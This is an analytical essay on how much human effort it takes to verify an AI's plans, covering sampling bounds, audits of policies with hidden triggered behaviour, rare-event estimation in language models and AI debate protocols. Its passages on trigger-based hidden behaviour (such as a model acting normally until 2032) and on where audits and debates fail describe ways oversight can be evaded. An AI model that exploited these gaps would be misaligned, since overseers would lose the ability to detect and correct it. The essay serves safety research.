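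When the pattern is more complicated, a natural approach is to ask the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Dasgupta proves that, with $N$ equally likely possibilities, this greedy rule needs on average at most $4 \ln N$ times as many questions as the best strategy. This bound is loose, since the factor is about 28 for 1,024 possibilities. The rule can also do badly when the probabilities are very unequal. In one of Dasgupta's examples, the best strategy averages fewer than three questions, while the greedy rule's average grows in proportion to the number of possibilities.

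Defects might also come in one unbroken run, for example because a bad contractor worked on consecutive steps. Dasgupta studies such runs among $m$ cases placed around a circle. If the run is random, the average number of questions is only on the order of $\log m$, because most runs are long enough to find quickly and bisection then locates both ends. But the worst case takes all $m$ questions, because no strategy can rule out a single bad case without asking about every case. Dasgupta finds the same difficulty in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* whenever the bad region may be very small, and extra adaptivity doesn't remove it.

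### The path of a sound plan

A certificate for a sound plan is a set of answers that rules out every unacceptable outcome. However its questions are ordered, a correct decision tree must ask at least as many as there are answers in the plan's smallest certificate. *Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2006) describes each input as following a single path through the tree, and counts the bits examined along it, which here are the answers to the questions. Suppose a sound plan's path ends in approval, but the answers on it don't form a certificate. Then some unacceptable outcome agrees with all of those answers, so it would follow the same path and be wrongly approved. The answers on the path must therefore include a certificate.

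In the flood-defence plan only one outcome is acceptable, so only one path of questions ends in approval, and every answer on it is "sound". The authority could write down these questions before it started, so adaptive questioning has no advantage over a fixed list for approving the plan. Drill-down helps only when a coarse answer reveals a fault, which it then locates quickly.

The contingent plan is different because its many acceptable outcomes have different certificates. Each certificate contains eleven answers, and the authority uses the switches to find which certificate applies. Adaptive questioning helps the authority find an existing certificate but can't make it smaller.

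Questions that cover more steps make certificates smaller. With questions that cover any 64 steps, 16 "no" answers certify the flood-defence plan. If one answer is "yes", six more questions locate a defect in that block. With questions that cover all 1,024 steps, a single "no" certifies the plan. The authority saves effort here because it can ask about more steps at once, not because it can drill down.

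Knowledge about how defects occur has a similar effect. If the authority is certain that defects come only in runs of at least 128 consecutive steps, it needs to ask only about steps 128, 256, 384 and so on, eight in all, because every such run includes at least one of them. If the authority is wrong, it will miss a single defect in step 700.

With single-step questions, a better planner's plans therefore take more questions to check on average. If a better AI lowers the chance of a defect in each step from 1% to 1 in 100,000, the average for an authority that asks about the steps in order rises from about 100 questions to about 1,019, because almost every plan is now sound and has to be checked to the last step. An overseer who uses poor plans to estimate how many questions checking takes will underestimate the number for good ones.

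### What the reporter must know to answer a group question

The question "Is any of steps 1 to 512 defective?" is harder to answer truthfully with "no" than with "yes", because the reporter must be right about all 512 steps instead of knowing of one defect. "No" is also the answer that leads to approval.

A reporter's answers can be honest without being truthful. Suppose a reporter knows only that each step has a 1% chance of being defective, and it honestly gives the most probable answer. Asked whether a block of 128 steps contains a defect, it will say yes, since the chance of at least one is 72%. Asked about either half of that block, it will say no, because the chance for 64 steps is only 47%. Drilling down is also useful here because the contradiction reveals that the first answer was a statistical guess. But if the authority asked only about the plan's sixteen blocks of 64 steps, the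 reporter would answer no each time, and those answers would be consistent with one another. The authority would then approve the plan, although it almost certainly contains a defect.

Group questions also have to cover how steps interact, as when the new road cuts off access to a pumping station. In that case, the truthful answer to "Is any of these steps defective?" is no if "defective" refers to each step on its own. The authority would need up to 523,776 questions to rule out conflicts one pair of steps at a time. "Will all the pumping stations be working and accessible when the plan is complete?" covers many of those conflicts in one question, but the reporter has to know the joint result of the steps to answer it. A system that predicts how the entire plan unfolds may know this, but one that has assessed each step separately probably doesn't.

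### Does checking effort have to grow with the plan?

For verification, Liang's claim that human effort grows in proportion to the task takes the form

$$H_{\text{verify}} \geq c_v E ,$$

where $E$ is the number of separate decisions in the task and $c_v$ is a positive constant that depends on how far the person trusts the system. For the original flood-defence plan with single-step questions, this is exactly right.

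Liang assumes this proportion from the start. The model adds up four kinds of human effort (specifying the task, verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work), each assumed to be proportional to $E$, so the total is too. Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping". In the simulations, effort grows almost exactly in proportion to $E$, but this isn't independent evidence that checking has to work this way, because they assign a fixed amount of verification effort to every decision.

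The model assumes that decisions are roughly independent, that each is either routine or new to the AI, that verification requires inspecting the output, that people know what they want at the outset, and that the AI doesn't learn during the task. Liang discusses what happens when each assumption fails. If decisions form a hierarchy, one high-level choice can settle many lower ones, although Liang expects the effort of specifying the task to remain nearly proportional to $E$ in practice. If the AI learns quickly enough during the task, that effort might grow only as $\log E$.

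For an overseer who asks questions, the assumption about inspection matters most. In decision-tree terms, it means that every approval certificate contains at least a fixed fraction of the plan. The contingent plan violates it, with certificates of 11 answers out of 1,034. The pump plan does too. If everything is sound, approving its 1,024 steps takes 32 questions, and for larger plans with the same square arrangement, the number of questions grows as the square root of the number of steps. With a truthful reporter that answers questions about the whole plan, the assumption fails completely.

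These cases also count against Liang's proposition that effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant. The proposition follows from the model's assumptions, but the effort of verifying by questions can grow as the logarithm or square root of the task's size. Liang seems to expect that the proposition could fail, calling it the model's sharpest prediction and "the one most likely to be wrong".

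Two of Liang's arguments are harder to set aside, and the first is that errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, a run of $k$ steps succeeds with probability $p^k$. To keep every run between checkpoints at least 80% reliable, a person has to check every 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable, which means 47 checkpoints for the flood-defence plan. At 99.9%, they have to check every 223 steps, which means five checkpoints. A more reliable AI needs far fewer checkpoints, but doubling the length of the plan still roughly doubles the number. This calculation applies to an authority that supervises the work as it happens and corrects mistakes, but not to one that can get truthful predictions about the finished plan before approving it.

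The second argument concerns the standard. Liang imagines giving an AI \$10,000 and asking for an app that earns \$100,000 a year. The goal takes one sentence to state and looks equally easy to check. But when the person sees the proposal, they discover further preferences. For example, they may not want an app that is legally doubtful, or one whose income collapses after six months. Liang claims that such preferences keep surfacing as the work becomes more complex, and that each one adds something to specify.

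The coastal authority could have the same experience. "Will the town flood?" is one question, but a plan with 1,024 steps may also drain a wetland, bankrupt a contractor or close the harbour for two summers, and the authority may not realize that it objects to these outcomes until somebody mentions them. Asking about groups of steps doesn't solve this, because the authority must first decide what would count as a defect. Liang doesn't measure how quickly new requirements appear. If every hundred steps added one, the flood-defence plan would have about ten and a plan ten times as long would have about a hundred. The number of questions would again grow in proportion to the length of the plan, even if a reporter could answer each question for all the steps at once.

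## Rare and hidden bad outcomes

Even if all 1,024 steps of the flood-defence plan are sound, the town may still flood, because storms, tides and breakdowns depend partly on chance. If a plan has $T$ stages and each can turn out in $b$ ways by chance, there are $b^T$ possible histories. With four kinds of weather in each month of the ten-year plan, there are $4^{120}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{72}$. An overseer willing to accept a small risk can check such a plan by sampling, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of histories. Sampling is much less useful when the overseer must find a single hidden defect or can't accept even a tiny risk.

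### Sampling possible histories

The reporter draws a history at random, using the probabilities it predicts for the real world, and the overseer asks, "Does the town flood in this one?" Suppose the true chance of a flood is at least $\varepsilon$. Then one draw is free of floods with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and $n$ independent draws are all free of floods with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To make this smaller than some chosen error probability $\delta$, the overseer needs

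$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} .$$

Showing with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) that the risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean samples. Neither $b$ nor $T$ appears in the formula, so a plan for a century would need no more samples than a plan for a decade. The 95% means that if the risk were one in a million or more, a sample of this size would be entirely clean at most 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that the plan is safe.

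At a minute per question, 3 million questions would take 5.7 years, so in practice a machine would have to judge the samples. The test can also reject a good plan. If the true risk is one in ten million, a tenth of what the authority allows, there is still a 26% chance of at least one flood among the 3 million histories. An authority that allows one flood in the sample needs about 4.7 million histories for the same confidence.

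The more often a risk recurs, the smaller $\varepsilon$ has to be. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query, which will produce about one a day if it receives a million queries a day. If the flood-defence plan's gate software makes a decision every minute, it will make about 5.3 million decisions over ten years. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, at least one failure is 99.5% likely. Keeping the ten-year risk below 1% would require a failure rate of about two in a billion, which would take about 1.6 billion clean samples to establish.

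Sampling cannot show that the risk is zero. To rule out every bad history by checking them one at a time, the overseer would have to ask about all $4^{120}$ histories.

### Spot checks for a single defect

The authority could also choose steps at random and ask whether each is sound. If exactly one of the 1,024 steps is defective, $m$ different random checks find it with probability $m/1{,}024$, so a 95% chance takes 973 checks. Checking everything would take only 51 more. (If the authority carelessly allowed the same step to come up twice, it would need 3,067 checks, three times as many as there are steps.)

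Spot checks work far better when there are many defects:

| Defective steps among 1,024 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 973 |
| 2 | 795 |
| 10 | 264 |
| 100 | 29 |

An authority that only wanted to know whether fewer than 1% of the steps were defective could be 95% confident after at most 299 clean checks, however long the plan was. This follows from the sampling formula with a tolerance of 1%. The original flood-defence rule allows no defective steps, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the plan's length.

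### Small pockets of failure

Choosing questions adaptively doesn't help much when the unacceptable cases form a small pocket that could lie anywhere, because each answer of "acceptable" rules out only one possible location.

Dasgupta measures the difficulty by dividing the circle of cases described earlier into $1/\varepsilon$ slices, each with probability $\varepsilon$. If exactly one slice is bad, a questioner must check about half of them to have an even chance of finding it, even if each question is chosen using the earlier answers. Dasgupta represents the possible rules for sorting the cases as a star, with "everything is acceptable" at the centre and one spoke for each slice, so that each question cuts off one spoke.

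For example, a gate might jam under only one of 1,000 equally likely combinations of wind and tide. The authority would need 950 questions about individual combinations for a 95% chance of finding it, and 1,000 to be certain that no combination jams the gate.

A larger pocket is much easier to find. If the gate jams in 5% of all cases, it takes about twenty random questions on average to find an example. Dasgupta also describes how unusual cases can help with small pockets. In his example, the pool includes a few unusual cases, and the boundary that cuts off only a tiny part of the ordinary cases divides the unusual ones in half. The questioner finds the boundary among the unusual cases first and then follows it back to the ordinary ones. The authority could try something similar by asking about storms far worse than any on record, but this works only if the gate's failures follow the same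 simple rule in those storms as in ordinary ones.

Such difficult cases are common in theory. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) define the *star number*, roughly the largest number of spokes a star can have for a given family of rules. They show that almost all earlier measures of the difficulty of active learning equal the star number in the worst case. They also note that most families of rules of interest seem to be hard, meaning that choosing questions adaptively is little better in the worst case than learning from random examples.

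However, these results count the questions needed to be sure of the answer. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman distinguish this from the number needed to have the right answer. A learner can start by guessing that there is no bad pocket. If that is true, the guess is right before any questions are asked, but confirming it with high confidence still takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions. If there is a pocket of width $w$, about $1/w$ random questions find it and bisection then locates its edges. The learner's guess therefore soon becomes accurate in either case, although the learner may have no way of knowing that it has. This helps someone who wants a predictor that is usually right, but an overseer needs grounds for approving the plan, so they need the larger number of questions required to be sure.

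### Policies that differ on one hidden branch

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, a June 2026 preprint by Shihab, Akter and Sharma, studies the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error to earn reward. The system's *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Many policies can earn the same reward but behave differently in rare situations. An auditor who receives a finished policy may ask what it would do in any situation, one situation at a time.

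The main example is an artificial environment with $M$ branches. The system moves at random from the starting point to one of the branches. Every action earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal. The auditor knows that the policy is one of $M$ candidates, and that candidate $i$ takes an unusual action on branch $i$ and the standard action on all the others. A question about branch 212 therefore identifies the policy if the policy is candidate 212, and otherwise only rules that candidate out.

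The general theorem applies whenever the candidates have *sparse signatures*, meaning that in any situation at most $b$ of them depart from the standard response. If all $M$ candidates are equally likely, $n$ questions can expose at most $nb$ of them, and if the right one isn't among those, the auditor has to guess from the rest. The chance of success is therefore at most $(nb+1)/M$, and to succeed with probability $1-\delta$ the auditor needs

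$$n \geq \frac{(1-\delta)M - 1}{b} .$$

With 1,024 hidden branches and $b=1$, the auditor needs 921 questions for a 90% chance of success and 972 for a 95% chance. The second figure is one fewer than the 973 spot checks above because the auditor can make a final guess without asking another question.

The word "exponentially" in the title describes how the number of questions grows with the variety of near-optimal policies. Shihab and colleagues measure this variety by the logarithm of the number of clearly different kinds of behaviour among the policies. The 1,024 candidates have a variety of ten bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of questions. The number of questions therefore grows only in proportion to the number of branches.

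Variety alone doesn't make auditing hard. As a control, Shihab and colleagues use an 8-by-8 grid in which the system walks from one corner to the opposite one. There are 3,432 shortest routes, all equally good, but the auditor can identify the correct one with 14 questions by asking about each move in order. Half of the routes begin by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half the candidates. The hidden-branch environment has fewer than a third as many candidates but takes 921 questions for a 90% chance of success. Shihab and colleagues call their central claim "conditional rather than universal" because it requires both many different policies and sparse signatures.

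The number of questions also depends on the auditor's task. The exact-query theorem requires the auditor to identify the policy, or at least describe its behaviour closely, which is harder than deciding whether to approve it. In the hidden-branch environment, if only candidate 700 were unacceptable, one question about branch 700 would be enough to decide. If every candidate were acceptable, the auditor wouldn't need to ask anything. The theorem is relevant to approval when any unusual action would be unacceptable and the policy might have none, because the auditor is then again looking for one defect among 1,024 steps.

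A second theorem concerns detection when the auditor sees only one randomly chosen action per question and must decide whether all $M$ suspicious situations are normal or one of them triggers abnormal behaviour. Let $\beta$ be the average evidence, measured by KL divergence, that one sample from the affected situation gives for telling normal from abnormal behaviour. Any method whose probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at most one third needs on the order of $M/\beta$ samples. For example, suppose the policy normally chooses a certain action 50% of the time, but 54% of the time in the affected situation. For 1,024 situations, this gives a scale of 640,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. Shihab and colleagues conservatively estimate that a practical scanning method would need about 22 million.

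They also estimate how many samples an audit would need for a simulated robot in a maze with 160 candidate trigger points: roughly 8,000 for a small change in the robot's movements and 320 for a change five times as large. They imposed these changes themselves, and say the exercise doesn't prove that all such environments are hard to audit.

The proposed remedy is to restrict the policies rather than ask more questions. The developer starts from a trusted reference policy and penalizes the system for departing from it. On a 6-by-6 grid with 252 equally good routes, a small penalty leaves 16 routes acceptable under the training objective, and a penalty five times as large leaves only the reference route. For the coastal authority, this would mean requiring the AI to stay close to a plan that engineers have already checked. That requirement is sensible if such a plan exists, but it also rules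 out better plans that look very different.

### Cheap screening before careful checks

An overseer can often get a rough idea of which steps deserve a careful check from signs that are easy to look up, such as a contractor's record, an unusually low price or an automated warning. In *Epistemic Throughput*, Lei You (2026) works out how much such screening can help when careful checks are scarce.

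In the model, an overseer screens $K$ items and carefully checks $B$ of them. A fraction $p$ of the items are worth checking, and the screening signal carries $J$ bits of information about whether an item is one of them. Whatever rule the overseer uses to select items, the fraction of careful checks that turn out to be worthwhile is at most

$$p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2} \cdot \frac{JK}{B}} .$$

The first term is the success rate of random checks, and the second is the most that screening can add. If the signal carries no information, $J$ is zero and only $p$ remains, so the number of careful checks needed to learn a given amount grows as $1/p$. Finding one defect then takes about a hundred checks if one step in a hundred is defective, and about a million if one step in a million is.

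Suppose 1% of the 1,024 steps are defective and the authority can make only 20 careful checks. A signal carrying a thousandth of a bit per step could raise the success rate from 1% to at most about 14%. An ordinary signal will usually fall well short of that. If the screening scores follow a bell curve, You's approximation for weak signals gives a success rate of about 2%.

The distribution of scores matters because the overseer checks only the highest-scoring steps. If the scores follow a bell curve, the benefit of screening more steps grows slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of $K/B$, but it can grow as a power of $K/B$ if extreme scores are more common. So a signal that occasionally shows that a step is almost certainly defective can be more useful than one that is slightly informative about every step.

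The model assumes that the items are independent and that nobody is trying to fool the screening. It also covers only how to find informative items, not how to certify the rest. If the 20 most suspicious steps are sound, the authority learns something about its screening signal, but the other 1,004 steps may still contain a defect.

### Asking about every branch at once

All these searches are long because each question concerns only one step, one branch or one history. With a truthful reporter, the overseer could instead ask a group question, such as "Is there any branch in which the gates jam?" A "no" would cover every branch, including those nobody thought to ask about. In the hidden-branch environment, "Does the policy take an unusual action on any branch?" would replace 1,024 separate questions, if detecting an unusual action were enough.

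*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies a similar kind of question, which asks whether all the cases in a region have the same stated label. Suppose a straight line separates the points on a map into acceptable and unacceptable. In the worst case, a learner who asks about one point at a time needs a number of questions proportional to the number of points. With region questions, the learner draws two lines that cut the map into four regions, each containing about a quarter of the points. The unknown boundary can cross at most three of these regions, so all the points in at least one region have the same label. The learner finds such a region with at most eight questions, two for each region, then repeats the procedure on the remaining points. For a million points, this takes about 400 questions.

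They also show that the questions can't always be simple. For some families of rules, if the allowed regions are too simple compared with the rules, the number of questions again grows as a power of the number of cases. The overseer therefore needs a language rich enough to describe the relevant regions. It is easy to ask about "any branch" of a plan, but the harm may be harder to describe. For example, an overseer who asks only about jammed gates won't learn that the plan closes the harbour for two summers.

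The reporter must also have done the search, and nobody can simulate $4^{120}$ histories one by one. If the reporter simulated 10,000 and found no flood, it might honestly answer no, although the risk could easily be as high as 3 in 10,000. The sampling bound still applies in that case, because the overseer has only handed the sampling to the reporter. The answer is much stronger if it rests on an argument that covers all the histories together, such as a calculation showing that the embankments are higher than the water could rise. It is worth asking a second question, "Does your answer rest on a sample?", to find out which kind of answer it is.

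When asked whether a chance event could happen, a truthful reporter will often have to say yes, because some extreme series of storms could flood almost any town. A more useful question would be "Is the chance of a flood greater than one in a million?" The overseer still asks only one question, but the reporter needs a way to estimate very small probabilities.

### Estimating very small probabilities

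Researchers have begun to develop such methods for language models, where the rare event is a harmful or unusual output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem of estimating probabilities too small to estimate by random sampling. Wu and Hilton worry that an event that is extremely rare under one set of conditions may become common under another. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

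Angell and colleagues show how misleading a few samples can be. They gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained language models. When they took only the most likely response to each request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer to correct for the change. The coastal authority could do the same with storms. If severe storms occur in one history in a thousand but in half of the simulated ones, each simulated history with a severe storm should count as 1/500 of a history. In their tests, this method matched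 ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to recognize harmful answers, which sometimes misses them.

The estimates also depend heavily on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about one in a million. An ordinary rewording raised it to 19%. A low estimate for one question or scenario may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in a very similar one.

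Other methods approach the rare event in stages. *Multilevel splitting* writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, for example one in a billion as nine successive chances of one in ten. At each stage, it keeps the samples that have come closest to the event and generates new ones from them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to the internal activations of very small language models, for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. They report that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero, which could be disastrous if an overseer trusted it. Their own method was often the most accurate when errors in both directions mattered equally, but a rival that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates mattered much more. An overseer deciding whether to approve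 a dangerous plan would usually prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

Two recent papers use related ideas without training a special sampling model or looking inside the original one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a prompt makes a model use excessive resources. It tests twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needs as few as 200 evaluations. These probabilities apply to prompts from a distribution that the method constructs, which may not resemble real users' prompts.

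Extrapolation takes even fewer questions but is less reliable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in a test set and extends it to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. Because only ten points determine the line, the forecast can change noticeably with the choice of test set.

Methods that rely on samples from today's conditions could miss a failure that depends on the year being 2032. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore looks for ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without running the system on particular inputs. An algorithm would calculate the estimate from an explanation of the network's structure, an approach that the center's *Competing with sampling* develops further. This explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible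 to people, so the overseer would see only the resulting number. In the most general case, the researchers hope only to match the performance of sampling, so even if they succeed, some plans may have rare failures whose probability nobody can estimate more efficiently than by sampling.

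## Using a second AI to point to the flaw

Most questions in a spot check go to steps that turn out to be sound. If a second AI could point to the defect, the authority could check only that step. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of arrangement, called *debate*, as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One AI defends the plan, another attacks it, and the authority judges between them by checking only the point on which they disagree.

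A debate can narrow a large dispute quickly. Suppose the attacker claims an embankment will collapse. The defender cites a soil survey, the attacker replies that the survey covered the opposite bank, and the judge settles the matter by looking at one map. The judge doesn't have to believe either AI, but needs a reliable way to check the last disputed point, either by inspecting it or by asking a truthful reporter.

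### Eleven questions instead of 1,024

Ten binary digits are enough to number the steps of the flood-defence plan. The attacker names a step that it claims is defective, and the authority reads the ten digits and checks that step. The authority rejects the plan if the step is defective and approves it otherwise. An attacker that has found no defect still has to name a step, and then it loses. The authority needs eleven yes/no answers, ten for the step's number and one for its condition, compared with 1,024 when it works alone. If answers can be short strings instead of yes or no, it needs only two, because one answer can give the whole number.

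Confirming that one step is sound is far from verifying the whole plan. The authority approves the plan because the attacker would have named a defect if it had found one, so the verdict is only as reliable as the attacker's search.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, turn this count into a general measure. They take a Boolean function $f$ of $n$ input bits, which here are the marks on the steps. Both debaters know the input. They write messages in turn for $k$ rounds, with $\alpha_i$ for the defender's messages and $\beta_i$ for the attacker's. The judge then reads some bits of the input and of the messages, choosing each in the light of the earlier ones, and gives a verdict $V$. If 1 means "reject", the rules of the debate are valid when, for every input $x$,

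$$f(x) = 1 \iff \forall \alpha_1\, \exists \beta_1 \dots \forall \alpha_k\, \exists \beta_k : V(x, \alpha, \beta) = 1 .$$

The attacker can win if the plan is unacceptable, and the defender can win if it is acceptable, whatever the opponent writes. The *debate query complexity* of $f$, written $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read in the worst case under any valid rules. Bits that the debaters write but the judge doesn't read don't count.

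For the flood-defence plan, no set of rules gets below eleven. A judge who reads at most ten bits follows a decision tree with room for 1,023 questions, so there is at least one step, say step 700, that the judge never checks. Now let the defender argue as it would for a fully sound plan, and let the attacker argue as it would for a plan whose only defect is in step 700. The same exchange could occur with either plan, and in both cases the side that is right has argued as well as it can. The judge reads the same bits and gives the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the plans. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that

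$$DQC(f) > \log_2 n$$

for every function that depends on all $n$ of its inputs. The eleven-question strategy fills its decision tree completely, with 1,023 places for reading the attacker's ten digits and 1,024 for checking the steps.

### Why a judge gains little from tossing coins

An overseer working alone can use random checks to search for defects. In a debate the attacker does the searching, so random checks add little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must read at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits if the function depends on all $n$ of its inputs. For the flood-defence plan that is seven bits instead of eleven.

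The proof again uses pairs of inputs that differ in one step and have opposite verdicts, with the same debate for both inputs. If a judge reads fewer than $\log_2 n - 3$ bits, the decision tree covers fewer than an eighth of the steps. The judge therefore can't tell the two inputs apart in at least seven eighths of the pairs, and is wrong about one input in each of those pairs. The error rate is at least 7/16, which is more than a third.

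### Following the dispute through a circuit

Other acceptability rules need other debates, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from *circuits*. A circuit computes a Boolean function using gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both bits are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. The circuit's *size* is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the final output.

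The debaters start at the output and work backwards. If the attacker claims that an OR gate gives 1, it must point to an input of that gate which is 1. If the defender claims that an AND gate gives 0, it must point to an input which is 0. Each choice takes one bit. Eventually they reach an input of the whole circuit, which the judge checks, so

$$DQC(f) \leq \text{depth} + 1 .$$

The pump plan has 32 banks of 32 pumps and needs at least one sound pump in each bank. In a debate over this plan, the attacker names a bank in which it claims every pump will fail, which takes five bits. The defender uses another five bits to name a pump in that bank that it claims will work, and the judge checks that pump. This takes eleven questions in total, fewer than the 32 answers in the plan's approval certificate. Debate can't reduce the number of questions for the contingent plan with ten switches, which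 depends on 1,034 inputs but takes only eleven questions without any help.

### Cross-examination

The depth bound is poor for a long chain of calculations. Suppose the authority tolerates up to ten defects and uses a circuit that goes through the steps in order, keeping a running count of defects. Each step adds to the depth, so the path from the first step to the verdict passes through more than 1,000 gates.

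*Cross-examination* avoids reading the whole path. The defender writes down the value of every gate, and the attacker names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If every gate were right, the final verdict would be right too, so a false verdict always leaves at least one such gate to name. (If the defender's own figures show that the plan is unacceptable, the attacker points to the output.) The judge reads the number of the disputed gate, its claimed value and its two inputs, which gives

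$$DQC(f) \leq \log_2(\text{size}) + 3 .$$

Keeping an 11-bit running count takes about 22 gates per step, or roughly 22,500 in total, so the judge reads at most 18 bits. For the original rule, a circuit of 1,023 OR gates gives a bound of 13 bits, which is slightly worse than the depth bound.

| Plan | Worst case without help | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Every step must be sound | 1,024 | 11 |
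| 32 banks of 32 pumps | 1,024 | 11 |
| Up to ten defects allowed | 1,024 | at most 18 |
| No two steps may conflict | 523,776 | at most 20 |
| Ten switches and 1,024 branches | 11 | 11 |

In the fourth row, the attacker needs 19 bits to name a pair of steps, and the judge must be able to tell whether the two steps conflict.

Cross-examination also works when one debater first has to produce an example. Suppose the authority will reject the flood-defence plan if any possible weather history floods the town, and everyone accepts a simulation with a billion gates as the test. The attacker writes down a history, the defender writes out the simulation for it, and the attacker points to an error. The judge reads 33 bits and doesn't need to read the whole history.

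### The rules that a short debate can settle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also establish which functions allow a judge to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$:

$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{ f : DQC(f) \leq O(\log n) \} .$$

PSPACE is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Many questions about games belong to this class, such as whether the first player can force a win on a large board. So do questions like "Can the gate operators keep the town dry whatever the weather does each month?", in which the weather and the operators take turns. The addition "/poly" means that the computer may also use extra information that depends only on the input's length and whose size is limited in the same way as the memory.

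One direction of the proof starts from the 2018 result that debates of reasonable length, with a judge who does a reasonable amount of computation, can settle every problem in PSPACE. That judge might have to read the entire debate, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the defender write out the judge's own computation and let the attacker point to an error in it. This reduces the reading to the logarithm of the computation's size. For the other direction, a judge who reads $a \log_2 n$ bits can look at only about $n^a$ different places across all possible debates. The debaters can skip the rounds the judge never looks at, and the judge's whole strategy fits in a table short enough to serve as the crib sheet.

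Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. That figure is better read as an order of magnitude, because the upper bound depends on the size of the judge's computation. For a million bits, the lower bound is 20 queries, and a rule that rejects a plan for any single defect takes at most 21. A more complicated rule can take more, but even if the judge's computation has $10^{18}$ gates, the judge reads at most 63 of the million bits.

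The overseer's rule must be one that a computation of manageable size can apply. A counting argument like the one for unaided questions shows that almost all acceptability functions of 1,024 steps require reading more than 1,000 bits, even with a debate. But it would be very hard to prove that a particular, efficiently computable rule requires reading many more than $\log_2 n$ bits. A lower bound of $\log_2 n + 6$ bits would imply that the rule needs circuits with at least $8n$ gates, and the best lower bound proved for such an explicit problem is about $5n$ gates.

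The mathematics is older than its use in AI safety. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied computations with alternating "for all" and "there exists" choices in 1981. In the 1990s, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor introduced *probabilistically checkable debates* and showed that a judge with some random bits can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of a suitably written debate. This is consistent with the logarithmic lower bound because their count leaves out the input, which the judge may read in full, whereas reading the input is most of the work in checking the flood-defence plan.

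### What the debaters and the judge must be able to do

These counts assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the attacker finds a defect whenever there is one. They also assume that the authority has written down its acceptability function beforehand, so the attacker can't win by pointing out a harm that the function doesn't cover. And the judge must be able to check one step correctly, although in cross-examination that step may be as simple as confirming that 1 AND 0 gives 0.

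The debate itself may be very long. In the weather example, the defender writes a billion gate values so that the judge only has to read 33 bits.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that the debaters will behave as the theory requires. The two must have similar abilities and a real incentive to win, and one must be willing to argue for the truth. Two copies of the same model might have similar abilities, but they may also miss the same defects.

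### When the attacker cannot find the flaw

An attacker with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020). They had just run a project in which people played the debaters.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and the defender claims that it is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that this is false. The defender then divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. To win, the attacker must pick an interval that contains one, but no known method can find such an interval in a reasonable time. The defender splits whichever interval the attacker picks into smaller ones, and the debate ends with the judge confirming a true but irrelevant claim.

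The judge can't side with an attacker just because it claims there is an error somewhere, since an attacker could claim the same about a sound argument. If the attacker in the flood-defence debate can tell that one of the 1,024 steps is defective but not which one, it can only guess, and the authority again has to spot-check nearly every step.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to make the defender write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a constant number of times, however long the argument is.

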